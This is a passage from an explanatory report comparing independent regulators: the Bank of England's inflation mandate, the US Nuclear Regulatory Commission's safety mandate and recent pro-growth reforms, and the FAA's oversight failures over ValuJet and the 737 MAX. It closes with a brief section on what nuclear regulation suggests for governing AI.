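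The Office for National Statistics produces the inflation figures, not the Bank. In April 2026 it reported that prices had risen by 3.3 per cent in the year to March, and the Bank of England's letter followed that month. The chancellor at the time, Rachel Reeves, replied on 30 April in HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026). The letter carries no penalty, but the governor has to give reasons for the miss in public, on a date that neither the governor nor the chancellor chose, and may have to do so again three months later.

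The Treasury can also take back control of monetary policy. After consulting the governor, it may order the Bank to follow its directions if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require them. The order lapses unless both Houses of Parliament approve it within 28 days, not counting long recesses, and in any case it ends after three months. While in force, it suspends the Bank's statutory objectives. No government had used the power when Salib and Ghazaleh wrote in 2025. Tucker accepts this kind of open, statutory override.

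### What investors made of the change

The announcement gave economists an unusually clean test of whether independence makes a promise more believable. The British government sells conventional bonds, which pay fixed sums, and index-linked bonds, whose payments rise with retail prices. The gap between their yields indicates how much inflation investors expect. Spiegel (1997), in *British Central Bank Independence and Inflation Expectations*, compared this gap before and after 6 May for bonds maturing in three different years.

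| Bonds maturing in | Expected inflation, 2 May | Expected inflation, 6 May | Fall over two weeks around the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 3.60% | 3.45% | 0.39 points |
| 2006 | 3.80% | 3.57% | 0.55 points |
| 2016 | 3.85% | 3.51% | 0.60 points |

The one-day fall for the longest bonds was ten times a typical movement over the previous 120 days. Brown also raised interest rates by a quarter of a point in the same speech, which could have lowered expected inflation by itself. But City forecasters had predicted a rise of at least that size, so it was probably not news. The pattern across the three bonds also suggests that independence was the cause. A single rate rise should matter most over the next few years, but expected inflation fell most for the period up to 2016.

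In a longer paper, *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Expectations*, Spiegel argues that the figures understate the effect. Some investors already thought that Labour would free the Bank eventually, or that Britain would join the euro and have to do so, and bond prices would have reflected those beliefs before the announcement. The figures could also overstate the effect, because Spiegel assumed that investors demand no extra yield for the risk that inflation turns out higher than they expect. If they do, part of the fall may have come from reduced uncertainty. The announcement did not wholly convince investors, who still expected inflation of about 3.5 per cent a year, roughly a point above the 2.5 per cent target of the time. However, the bonds and the target used slightly different price indices.

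Spiegel designed the study to avoid a weakness in earlier research, which had compared countries. Economists such as Alex Cukierman scored central banks on their legal independence and found that the more independent ones tended to have lower inflation. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers reported in 1993 that rich countries with independent central banks had achieved this without slower growth or higher unemployment, as the model of inflation bias predicts. But legal scores omit much that affects independence in practice, such as informal dealings with ministers and the personalities of those in charge. Cukierman and colleagues found that in developing countries, legal scores were a poor guide to inflation, and how often governors lost their jobs was a better one.

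Adam Posen, an economist who later sat on the Monetary Policy Committee, made a more fundamental objection in 1995. In some countries the financial sector strongly opposes inflation, and it may use its influence to obtain both an independent central bank and low inflation. The bank's legal status would then be a result of the country's dislike of inflation. British attitudes to inflation can hardly have changed overnight on 6 May, so this objection does not apply to Spiegel's result. But it is still a good reason to doubt that a country could get the same benefit by copying the statute without the public support behind it.

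### The misses since 2021

Inflation on the consumer prices index averaged 2 per cent from May 1997 to May 2022 (Economics Observatory, 2022), almost exactly what the government had asked for. By October 2022, after the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, inflation had reached 11.1 per cent.

During the Conservative leadership contest of 2022, candidates suggested changing the mandate to make the Bank tougher on inflation. Brown had already called in 2020 for the Bank to take unemployment as seriously as inflation, which would have replaced the ranking he had introduced. Neither proposal became law, and the government did not use its reserve power. The arrangement survived a miss of nine points, but that does not show how well the Bank had done its job.

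Answering that question requires separating bad luck from bad judgement. The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. He reported in April 2024 that its forecasts had become much less accurate, but that those of other central banks and British forecasters had worsened about as much. He recommended, among other things, that staff identify significant forecast errors and their causes, especially errors that unexpected shocks could not explain.

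As part of the response, the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) evaluates each forecast using only the data available when the Bank made it. It also allows for the assumptions fed into the Bank's models, such as the interest rates that financial markets expect, and for shocks that nobody could have foreseen. The remaining error is a rough measure of the faults in the Bank's own models and analysis. In the terms of Alesina and Tabellini's model, the report tries to remove some of the noise so that observers can learn more about the people in charge. The Bank is assessing itself, but it has published its methods and code so that outsiders can check them.

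Inflation rose again in 2026, when war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (November 2026) put it at 3.5 per cent in September and forecast about 5 per cent by the middle of 2027. Household energy bills and motor fuel accounted for about 60 per cent of the overshoot. Services prices, which monetary policy can reasonably be expected to influence, explained most of the rest.

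The economist Paul Ormerod thinks the committee has stopped pursuing its main objective. In *It's not the Bank of England's job to support the Chancellor*, published in May, Ormerod (2026) observed that inflation had been below 2 per cent in only one month of the previous five years, while every interest rate change since August 2023 had been a cut. He accused the committee of behaving as if it had the Federal Reserve's two equal goals, and said an immediate rise from 3.75 to 5 per cent would be reasonable.

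Under its remit, the committee can defend a miss on the grounds that trying to hold inflation at the target after a shock can make output unstable. The remit calls for a return to 2 per cent in the medium term, without giving a date. Tucker would say that a mandate expressed only in such terms cannot be monitored. The British mandate combines a precise number with a vague deadline, so anyone can see when inflation is too high, but people can argue for years about whether the Bank is bringing it down fast enough.

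The published votes help a little with that argument. In April 2026 the Bank's chief economist, Huw Pill, was the only member to vote for a rise. By November all nine members wanted one, eight to 4 per cent and the ninth to 4.25. "In my view, we waited too long," Pill told the Financial Times, as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Bank of England likely to raise interest rates further in 2027* (2026). An official in a government department could rarely have said this in public, and outsiders can check from the votes that he acted on this view at the time.

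### Who gained from asset purchases

Independent bodies are not supposed to make major choices about who gains and who loses. The Bank's purchases of government bonds are the hardest part of its record to reconcile with that condition. From 2009, with interest rates already close to zero, it created money to buy bonds, and by the end of 2021 it held almost £900 billion of them. The purchases lowered long-term interest rates and raised the prices of bonds and other assets, so people who already owned assets gained directly.

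In 2018, economists at the Bank estimated that the whole loosening of monetary policy after the financial crisis, including cuts in interest rates, had added about £3,000 to the wealth of an average household in the poorest tenth and about £350,000 to that of one in the richest tenth. They also found that standard measures of inequality had hardly changed, because those measures depend on proportional gains and the rich had started with far more. Without the stimulus, unemployment would have been higher, and younger and poorer people would have suffered most. Someone who judges fairness by gains in pounds will still think the Bank made a large distributional choice, while someone who compares the outcome with a deeper recession may not.

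The purchases also moved money between the Bank and taxpayers. The Treasury has indemnified the scheme since its creation in 2009, as a Bank of England letter of May 2026 confirms. The Treasury received the profits while interest rates were low and has covered losses since rates rose in 2022. The committee's decisions about how quickly to shrink the portfolio therefore affect the public finances.

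The Bank did get the chancellor's agreement before it began, as Tucker would require for such a novel use of its powers. Tucker would also want legislators to settle the distributive effects in advance, but Parliament could hardly have done that in 1998 for a policy the Bank had never used.

### More aims, by letter and by statute

A government can widen the Bank's mandate without changing the law, because the secondary objective is to support whatever the government says its economic policy is. By November 2024 the chancellor's annual letter covered energy security and the transition to net zero carbon emissions as well as growth and employment. Salib and Ghazaleh think the letters provide flexibility and democratic legitimacy, and quote Tucker's approving remark that such letters allow "slow-motion learning as the regime is applied".

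In November 2023 the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee warned that the Bank's growing list of aims could distract it from controlling inflation and draw it into political decisions. The committee asked the government to shorten the list and proposed that Parliament review the Bank's remit and performance every five years.

Ranking the objectives limits the damage, since the committee is not allowed to accept higher inflation to cut carbon emissions. But secondary aims can still influence a decision when more than one option is consistent with price stability. In 2021, after the government had added climate policy to the remit, the Bank began to favour companies with better climate records when it bought corporate bonds. This did not affect inflation, but officials had put into practice a preference that let some companies borrow slightly more cheaply than others.

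Parliament went further with the financial regulators. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gave a secondary objective to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, and to the Financial Conduct Authority, which polices markets and the treatment of customers. As far as is reasonably possible, both must now help the British economy compete internationally and grow over the medium to long term. Their original duties still come first, and they must stay in line with international standards. Their predecessor had to consider Britain's competitive position before the 2008 crisis, but Parliament later dropped that duty because many people blamed it for lax supervision.

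The wording ranks objectives as the monetary mandate does, but the first objective is much harder to observe. Hunt's *Independence with accountability* discusses this problem at New Zealand's central bank. Financial regulation has much the same commitment problem as monetary policy, but aims such as "soundness" and "efficiency" are hard to express as numbers, so it is hard to hold anyone to account for them. Inflation figures would eventually show if the Monetary Policy Committee gave up some price stability for growth, whereas a bank supervisor who gave up some soundness might look successful until the next crisis.

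The new objective has already affected decisions. In January 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority postponed the last part of the international capital rules for banks by a year, to January 2027. It cited competitiveness and growth, as well as uncertainty about when the United States would apply the rules. Later that year it allowed banks to pay senior executives' bonuses sooner, cutting the longest deferral from eight years to four.

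Ministers pressed the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which oversees the whole financial system, in the same direction. In November 2025 the chancellor wrote in HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (2025) that financial services were "at the heart of the government's growth mission". The following month the committee lowered its benchmark for the capital banks need from 14 to 13 per cent of risk-weighted assets. The timing alone does not prove that the committee gave way to pressure, because it had its own analysis to support the change and the 2023 objective does not apply to it.

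None of this establishes that the objective has made the economy grow faster. Growth depends on so much else that a regulator's contribution may never be visible. The regulators can measure how quickly they decide applications, and they publish those figures. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests a risk that they will pursue speed at the expense of care. A House of Lords committee that examined the objective in June 2025 had the opposite concern, criticising the regulators as too slow and too risk-averse. Both complaints could be justified, since an agency can process applications slowly and still set capital requirements too low.

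### New Zealand's dual mandate

New Zealand pioneered inflation targeting, and from 1989 the law gave its central bank the single objective of stable prices. In 2019 a Labour government added maximum employment as an equal objective. The government that took office in 2023 restored the single objective that year. After a review of its central bank, Australia instead wrote a dual mandate of price stability and full employment into law.

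The experiment provides little evidence about whether two equal goals lead to higher inflation. In 2022, inflation peaked at 7.3 per cent in New Zealand and 9.1 per cent in the United States, which both had dual mandates, and at 11.1 per cent in Britain, where price stability came first. Britain's dependence on imported gas explains some of the difference. New Zealand's unemployment was also unusually low at the time, so raising interest rates served both of its central bank's goals. A dual mandate becomes difficult when unemployment and inflation are both high, and New Zealand repealed its version before that happened.

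The reversal shows how far an independent bank's objective depends on the government of the day. Two successive governments rewrote it by ordinary legislation, as they were entitled to. Someone lending money for 20 years would have to guess what later governments might want, which weakens the commitment that delegation is meant to provide. British governments have changed the target's index and added to the secondary aims, but none since 1998 has replaced price stability as the primary aim.

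## Nuclear power: a safety regulator split from its promoter, then told to weigh the industry's growth

American nuclear regulators at first had to both promote the industry and keep it safe. For about 50 years after that, their only duty was safety. Since 2024 they have again had to consider the industry's growth.

In 1954 Congress ended the government's monopoly on nuclear technology and told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to continue making weapons, encourage private companies to build reactors, and protect the public from those reactors. According to Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*, officials were in a hurry to develop nuclear power because they feared that the Soviet Union would win a "nuclear power race" and gain influence over countries that needed energy; a shortage of electricity played little part. They knew that a serious accident could destroy the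 new industry, but they also worried that strict rules would discourage investors.

The conflict appeared almost at once. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), the AEC withheld this report from its overseers in Congress and from the governor of Michigan. The AEC's chairman attended the groundbreaking while the application was still under review, and the agency then granted a conditional permit. After the reactor reached full power, two of its 103 fuel assemblies melted, though no radiation escaped.

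A later dispute concerned emergency cooling. By 1967 the AEC's experts had accepted that a melting core might break through the containment building, so public safety depended on getting water to the core in time. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested this on a small model. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The model's core was only 9 inches long, against 144 inches in a power reactor, so the tests were far from conclusive. But according to the NRC's own history, the AEC tried to keep the results secret, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. The AEC was then seeking the president's support for its breeder programme, to which it had diverted money from safety research on existing reactors.

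According to a commentary in Public Utilities Fortnightly, there is no evidence that the AEC's regulatory division was anything but scrupulous. The NRC's history also records that the staff imposed many requirements against the industry's wishes. But the commissioners made the final decisions, and they had a reactor programme to protect. When they said that emergency cooling would work, outsiders could not tell whether they were making an engineering judgment or promoting the programme.

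By 1974 both critics and supporters of nuclear power wanted a separate regulator. Critics compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. Utilities were unhappy that the average wait for a construction permit had grown from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. After the Arab oil embargo, President Nixon hoped that a new agency would license plants faster. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The act divided the AEC into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The five-member NRC has said the act gave it "only one mission", to ensure adequate protection of public health, safety and the environment.

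The new mandate did not immediately change attitudes. In 1979, about half of a reactor's core melted in an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission then criticised the NRC for concentrating on licensing at the expense of safety, and found that some of the AEC's promotional philosophy persisted in key offices.

### Putting a number on safety

Adequate protection is a vague objective. In 1986 the NRC tried to define how safe a plant should be by adopting two numerical objectives. First, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to an average nearby resident's risk of prompt death from all other accidents. Second, a plant's operation should add no more than 0.1 per cent to nearby residents' risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

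Suppose 100,000 people live near a plant and 200 of them die of cancer each year. The objective allows the plant to cause 0.2 extra deaths a year, or one every five years. The annual total typically varies by about 14 by chance, so nobody could detect the extra deaths in local health records.

Engineers can more easily estimate how often a reactor's core is likely to suffer serious damage. In *SECY-89-102*, a memorandum giving the commissioners' instructions to their staff, Chilk (1990) called a probability below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year) a useful benchmark. The commissioners were also considering a guideline of less than one large release of radioactive material per million reactor-years. The two figures differ because a containment building should hold in most accidents. For one group of newer designs, the commissioners accepted the objective that containment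 fail in no more than one in ten core-damage accidents. The industry was aiming for one core-damage accident per 100,000 reactor-years in its future designs, which, with containment failing in one of ten, would mean about one large release per million.

These estimates come from probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each occurs, and calculate the chance that every safety system meant to stop it will fail. Suppose a leak happens once in 100 reactor-years, and each of two cooling systems fails once in 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both systems fail once in 10,000 times, and the leak damages the core once in a million reactor-years. Analysts add up the frequencies of all such sequences to get the plant's total frequency of core damage.

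The risk estimate depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. In March 1975, a technician using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation on electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment, including systems that were supposed to back each other up. If a fire like this made the two cooling systems in the example fail together once in 1,000 times, the estimated risk would be ten times higher.

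The first major study of this kind, directed by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, appeared later that year. It concluded that reactor accidents were a very small risk compared with fires, dam failures or air crashes. Critics replied that it had missed many routes to an accident, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and the operators misread the situation and sharply reduced the emergency cooling. Regulators had concentrated on the rupture of a large pipe, but the study had correctly identified the type of risk behind the accident, according to later analysis cited in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026). Its method was probably better at finding weak points than at estimating the total risk reliably.

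The totals remain disputed. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a long-standing critic of the industry, compared two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that an accident was about 13 times more likely at the newer plant, then revised the figure to twice as likely. In Chilk's memorandum, the commissioners told staff not to use the numerical objectives as licensing standards, because the results were too uncertain, and acknowledged that no one can quantify how well a plant is run in the same way.

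The NRC also chose these objectives itself. In Britain the chancellor sets the inflation target, but Congress left unelected commissioners to decide how much risk people living near a reactor should bear. Tucker would count that as a choice about values, which he thinks elected politicians should make.

### How little an accident-free decade proves

The United States has about 94 operating reactors. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage in a year, the fleet would average one event about every 106 years. The table shows how the public's experience would differ if the true risk were ten times lower or higher.

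| Chance of core damage per reactor-year | Average time between events | Chance of none in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,064 years | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 106 years | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 years | 39% |

A regulator that let the risk rise to ten times the benchmark would still have about a 40 per cent chance of an accident-free decade. One that met the benchmark exactly would have a 9 per cent chance of an accident over the same period, and would presumably be blamed for it. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, this is a job in which results depend far more on chance than on ability. Critics of the Bank of England get a new inflation figure every month, whereas critics of the NRC might wait a century for one clear result.

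Overseers therefore need evidence from events less serious than accidents. After Three Mile Island, investigators learned that similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the information and passed it on. The NRC set up an office to review operating data and stationed at least two inspectors permanently at each site. In 2000 it introduced the Reactor Oversight Process, under which it grades each problem at a plant by its importance for safety and responds accordingly. Both the industry's trade association and a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists praised the process. Outsiders can learn much more from the grades than from the accident record, but the grades still depend on a model of how a faulty pump or a missed test leads to a damaged core.

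### Whether a safety-only mandate made plants too expensive

A regulator whose only duty is safety will get the blame for an accident, but probably not for a plant that nobody builds. It therefore has a reason to demand more precautions than the public would want to pay for. It may also overlook the harm from whatever replaces nuclear power, such as air pollution from coal. The commentary in Public Utilities Fortnightly makes a version of this argument. It praises the NRC's staff but blames the agency's founding design for holding back new reactors.

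Some evidence supports the charge. The NRC issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. In a 1981 survey, plant operators complained that its constant new orders and reporting duties distracted them from running plants safely. In 1994 the consulting firm Towers Perrin found that inspectors often required more than the rules did, and 41 per cent of the plant employees it surveyed reported retaliation for refusing an NRC request. Utilities had commissioned that study, but a year later the NRC's own inspector general found that inspectors lacked a clear idea of how to focus on the most important safety issues.

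Others thought the NRC was too lenient. In 1997 congressional auditors criticised it for tolerating declining performance at some plants and failing to make their owners correct safety problems. Both criticisms may have been right, since a regulator can fuss over paperwork and still miss serious faults. The following year Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it based its oversight on risk and results. The NRC was already working on such an approach, which led to the Reactor Oversight Process. The threat shows why Tucker counts control of the budget as part of independence.

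It is harder to show that regulation caused the high cost of American reactors. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the first reactor took six years to get from construction permit to operating licence. The second, which received its permit in 1974, took 13, and the NRC's requirements were changing throughout. But construction costs had started to rise sharply before Three Mile Island, and utilities had stopped ordering new reactors by the end of 1978. The courts also caused some of the delay. A 1971 ruling requiring the AEC to examine each plant's environmental effects added about two years to the licensing decisions then pending.

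The next attempt to build reactors also failed for several reasons. By 2010 utilities had applied to build 28, and the NRC's annual budget had grown from $669 million to more than $1 billion to handle the work. But the industry had lost many of its suppliers and skilled workers. Longstreth and colleagues, who want faster licensing, attribute the collapse partly to cheap shale gas and a recession that slowed growth in electricity demand. They also list regulatory practices and new security requirements among the causes of higher costs, but the history does not show how much of the cost came from regulation.

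The NRC's mandate was also less single-minded than the charge implies. The NRC must secure adequate protection regardless of cost, but its Backfit Rule makes it weigh costs and benefits before ordering existing plants to do more than that. One of the rules that critics most dislike requires operators to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even when doses are already within the legal limits. That rule dates from 1972, before the NRC existed, when the AEC still had the job of promoting the industry. In 1968 most plants had released less than 3 per cent of the radioactivity allowed in liquids and less than 1 per cent of that allowed in gases. The AEC nevertheless proposed in 1971 to cut permissible releases about a hundredfold, partly to reassure the public and undercut its critics. An agency that wants an industry to grow may also over-regulate it, if it thinks growth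 depends on public trust.

### Growth returns to the mandate

By the 2020s both main parties supported nuclear power. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with large majorities. The Act cut licensing fees for developers of new reactor designs and required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy. Under the previous statement, the NRC licensed and regulated to provide reasonable assurance of adequate protection. Under the new one, adopted in January 2025, it protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. The British Parliament ranked its financial regulators' growth objective below their original duties, but the NRC's statement contains no such ranking and presents deployment as a means of protecting people.

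In May 2025 President Trump went further with Executive Order 14300, in which he accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" by guarding against remote risks while ignoring the risks of other energy sources. The order gave the NRC 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor, with fee caps to enforce the deadlines, and told it to completely revise its regulations. It also called for staff cuts outside reactor licensing.

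The order also required the NRC to reconsider its radiation standards. These rest on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is entirely safe. Radiation experts disagree about whether the model holds at very low doses, where any effect is too small to measure easily. In 2021, the NRC had rejected petitions to abandon the model.

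When Trump signed the order, the White House said it would not remove any of the five commissioners (NBC Los Angeles, *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*). But Trump later fired one of them, Christopher Hanson, as presidents can now do at independent agencies generally. At a Senate hearing in September 2025, Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who supports nuclear power, warned that the dismissal could weaken public support for the technology. He also worried about the officials whom the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting unit, had placed inside the NRC.

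By late 2026 the NRC had more than 25 new rules finished or in progress. One of them, Part 53, which Congress had requested before the order, became final in March and created an optional route to a licence for new reactor designs. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, notes that probabilistic risk assessment is central to this route, whereas the older routes mostly use it as a supplement. Applicants propose their own risk measures and the objectives their designs should meet. The final text omits the draft's phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" and relies on the NRC's general radiation rules instead. Campbell thinks this could indicate how the NRC will treat the standard elsewhere.

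In November the NRC changed the hearings in which opponents can contest a licence. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes three tracks. The most complex cases usually follow an 18-month schedule, and many others follow a 12-month one. The NRC dropped a proposal to limit representation by non-lawyers. The new rule applies to proceedings announced from 3 December 2026.

The NRC also narrowed the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had questioned the Detroit reactor in 1956 and was the first to warn that a melting core might escape its containment. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the committee will concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues from February 2027, unless the NRC receives significant objections first. The committee will stop reviewing the NRC's safety research every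 three years, and will lose the right to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. Its chairman supports the change. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance had earlier interviewed regulators and committee members and found the reviews valuable for new designs but generally not useful for familiar ones. This finding is a good reason to drop routine reviews, but it does not explain why the committee should lose its power to propose rules.

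Another new rule partly reconnects regulation with promotion. The executive orders let the Departments of Energy and Defense authorise reactors on federal land without the NRC, and the rule lets developers reuse data from those projects when they apply for a commercial licence. The Department of Energy succeeded the half of the AEC that promoted reactors. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* explains that applicants must still meet every NRC requirement and identify how the commercial plant differs from the demonstration. Opponents told the NRC that some of the data might be classified and that the departments may accept different levels of risk.

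The NRC needs enough experienced staff to check what applicants submit. Staff are leaving faster than usual, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the NRC had lost its most senior staff and that "they'll be replaced by interns and fellows".

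The NRC says its safety standards have not changed, but its staff must now meet deadlines, which are easy to measure, as well as protect safety, where a failure might not show for decades. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that staff will shift effort towards the deadlines. Longstreth and colleagues see signs that the reforms are producing good results, but warn that going too far could make the industry lose the public confidence that investors rely on.

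### The comparison with AI

Representative Ro Khanna has called for an AI agency like the NRC. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of those on domestic safety recommend a single outside body with a clear mandate to audit developers or respond to incidents.

One proposal borrows the principle that the applicant must prove its case, so a developer would have to show that its activities kept certain risks below thresholds fixed in advance. A regulator that was unsure could then refuse without proving danger. Another would have developers decide beforehand which events they must report. This would provide the kind of near-miss data nobody was collecting before Three Mile Island. A third draws on nuclear liability law, which makes a plant's operator liable for an accident, often up to a limit, and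 requires insurance or a government guarantee.

Hatz also lists objections to the comparison. AI is software, which is harder to monitor than uranium, and it advances much faster than nuclear technology. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. There is also no agreement about AI's dangers like the one about nuclear weapons that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful, even when it shows that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

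The differences between nuclear power and AI are most serious when measuring risk. A nuclear risk assessment combines the failure rates of valves, pumps and cables, many of which have long operating records. A frontier model has no equivalent list of parts. Some of the worst possible AI accidents would also involve a person deliberately trying to get past the safeguards, so multiplying the chances of independent failures would badly understate the risk. Reactors of one design may run for decades, which gives people time to learn from operating them, while a developer may replace a model within months.

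Even for reactors, the NRC did not adopt numerical safety goals until 1986, 32 years after Congress opened the industry to private companies. In 1956 the chairman of the advisory committee told Congress that, with so little operating experience, deciding whether the hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". A new regulator of frontier models would have to start in much the same way, asking the public to trust its judgment before it had a track record.

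## Aviation and offshore drilling: did conflicting duties cause the failures?

Twenty-two years after splitting the Atomic Energy Commission, Congress changed the mandate of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft and airlines and runs air traffic control. Since 1958, the law had required the FAA both to promote civil aviation and to keep it safe. Congress made the change after a crash that many people blamed on this double duty.

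On 11 May 1996, a fire in the cargo hold brought down ValuJet Flight 592 in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. ValuJet was a low-fare airline that had grown from 2 aircraft to about 50 in less than three years. In February, FAA staff had suggested reconsidering its operating certificate, but the agency chose to inspect it more closely instead. After the crash, the transportation secretary, Federico Peña, assured the public that the airline was safe. Five weeks later, ValuJet agreed with the FAA to stop flying.

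Critics accused the FAA of protecting an airline it was supposed to police. Transportation Secretary Federico Peña asked Congress to remove the agency's duty to promote aviation, and in October 1996 Congress did so and made safety and security the FAA's highest priorities. But the FAA still had a statutory duty to encourage and develop civil aviation, and the legislators who negotiated the final text wrote that they did not intend to alter the agency's organisation or functions. They wanted to address a public perception that promotion could conflict with safety.

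The promotional duty probably did not cause the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found that a maintenance contractor had packed old oxygen generators without the caps that stop them going off, and that ValuJet had failed to supervise the contractor. The board also blamed the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire extinguishers in that type of cargo hold. The board had recommended them after a cargo fire in 1988, but the FAA refused because it thought the cost exceeded the benefit. A regulator whose only duty is safety might have refused too. The NRC, for example, weighs costs before it demands more than adequate protection from existing reactors.

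### Boeing employees working for the FAA

The Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017, was a harder test of the new mandate. Boeing's own employees did much of the checking.

American law has long allowed the FAA to delegate this work, because manufacturers employ far more specialists than the agency does. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at each company, who reported to FAA staff. From 2009, a Boeing unit acted on the FAA's behalf, with about 1,500 people whom the company selected and managed. The FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 people.

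To get an aircraft certified, the manufacturer writes plans explaining how it will show that each part meets the rules. The FAA decides which plans to review itself and leaves the rest to the manufacturer's unit. By November 2016, Boeing's unit was responsible for 79 of the MAX's 91 plans, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general.

The FAA can divide the work sensibly only if it knows which features are dangerous. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and adjusted the tail to bring the nose back down. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail to about four times the original plan. Key FAA engineers did not learn of this until after the first crash.

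In October 2018, a false sensor reading led MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air flight repeatedly until the plane crashed off Indonesia. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

In September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported the results of its investigation, blaming Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy. It also blamed poor oversight by the FAA, which it attributed to capture. Boeing had assumed, for instance, that pilots would react to an MCAS malfunction within four seconds. In 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent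 of respondents in this role reported undue pressure.

The FAA also made poor use of information it had. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists, including a dispute over how well the MAX's rudder cables could survive an engine breaking apart.

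In 1996, Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation, more than 20 years before the agency certified the MAX. Narrowing a mandate changes what officials are supposed to aim for, but it doesn't give them more engineers or a way to know what a manufacturer has left out. Supporters of narrow mandates could reply that the 1996 law wasn't a proper test, because the FAA still had a duty to encourage aviation and Congress kept pressing it to delegate. An act signed 24 days before the Lion Air crash required the agency to make fuller use of the company units to which it delegated work. The reply is fair, but it also shows that the wording of a mandate may matter little when the legislators who narrowed it keep pushing the agency the other way.

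In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which left the FAA's mandate mostly unchanged but altered its relationship with manufacturers. The FAA must now approve the employees whom a company chooses to act on the agency's behalf, and must assign them advisers inside the agency. Company managers who interfere with these employees' work can be fined. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical systems such as MCAS, and the FAA may not delegate the approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will respond.

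These rules make it harder for a company to hide a problem, but its engineers still have to find it and be willing to report it. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the act reported that some Boeing employees still feared retaliation for raising concerns. The month before, part of the fuselage had blown out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. The NTSB mainly blamed Boeing's training and supervision, but it also found that FAA inspectors had failed to make the company fix a recurring problem in how it removed and recorded parts. This was a manufacturing fault, and the 2020 act dealt mostly with design, but it involved the same company and regulator, and the regulator was again relying on the company's records.

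### An investigator with no power to regulate

The NTSB has a much narrower job than the FAA. Congress created it in 1967 and passed a law in 1974 to separate it from the Department of Transportation, so that it could criticise the department's agencies. It investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes. It cannot make rules, certify aircraft or fine anyone.

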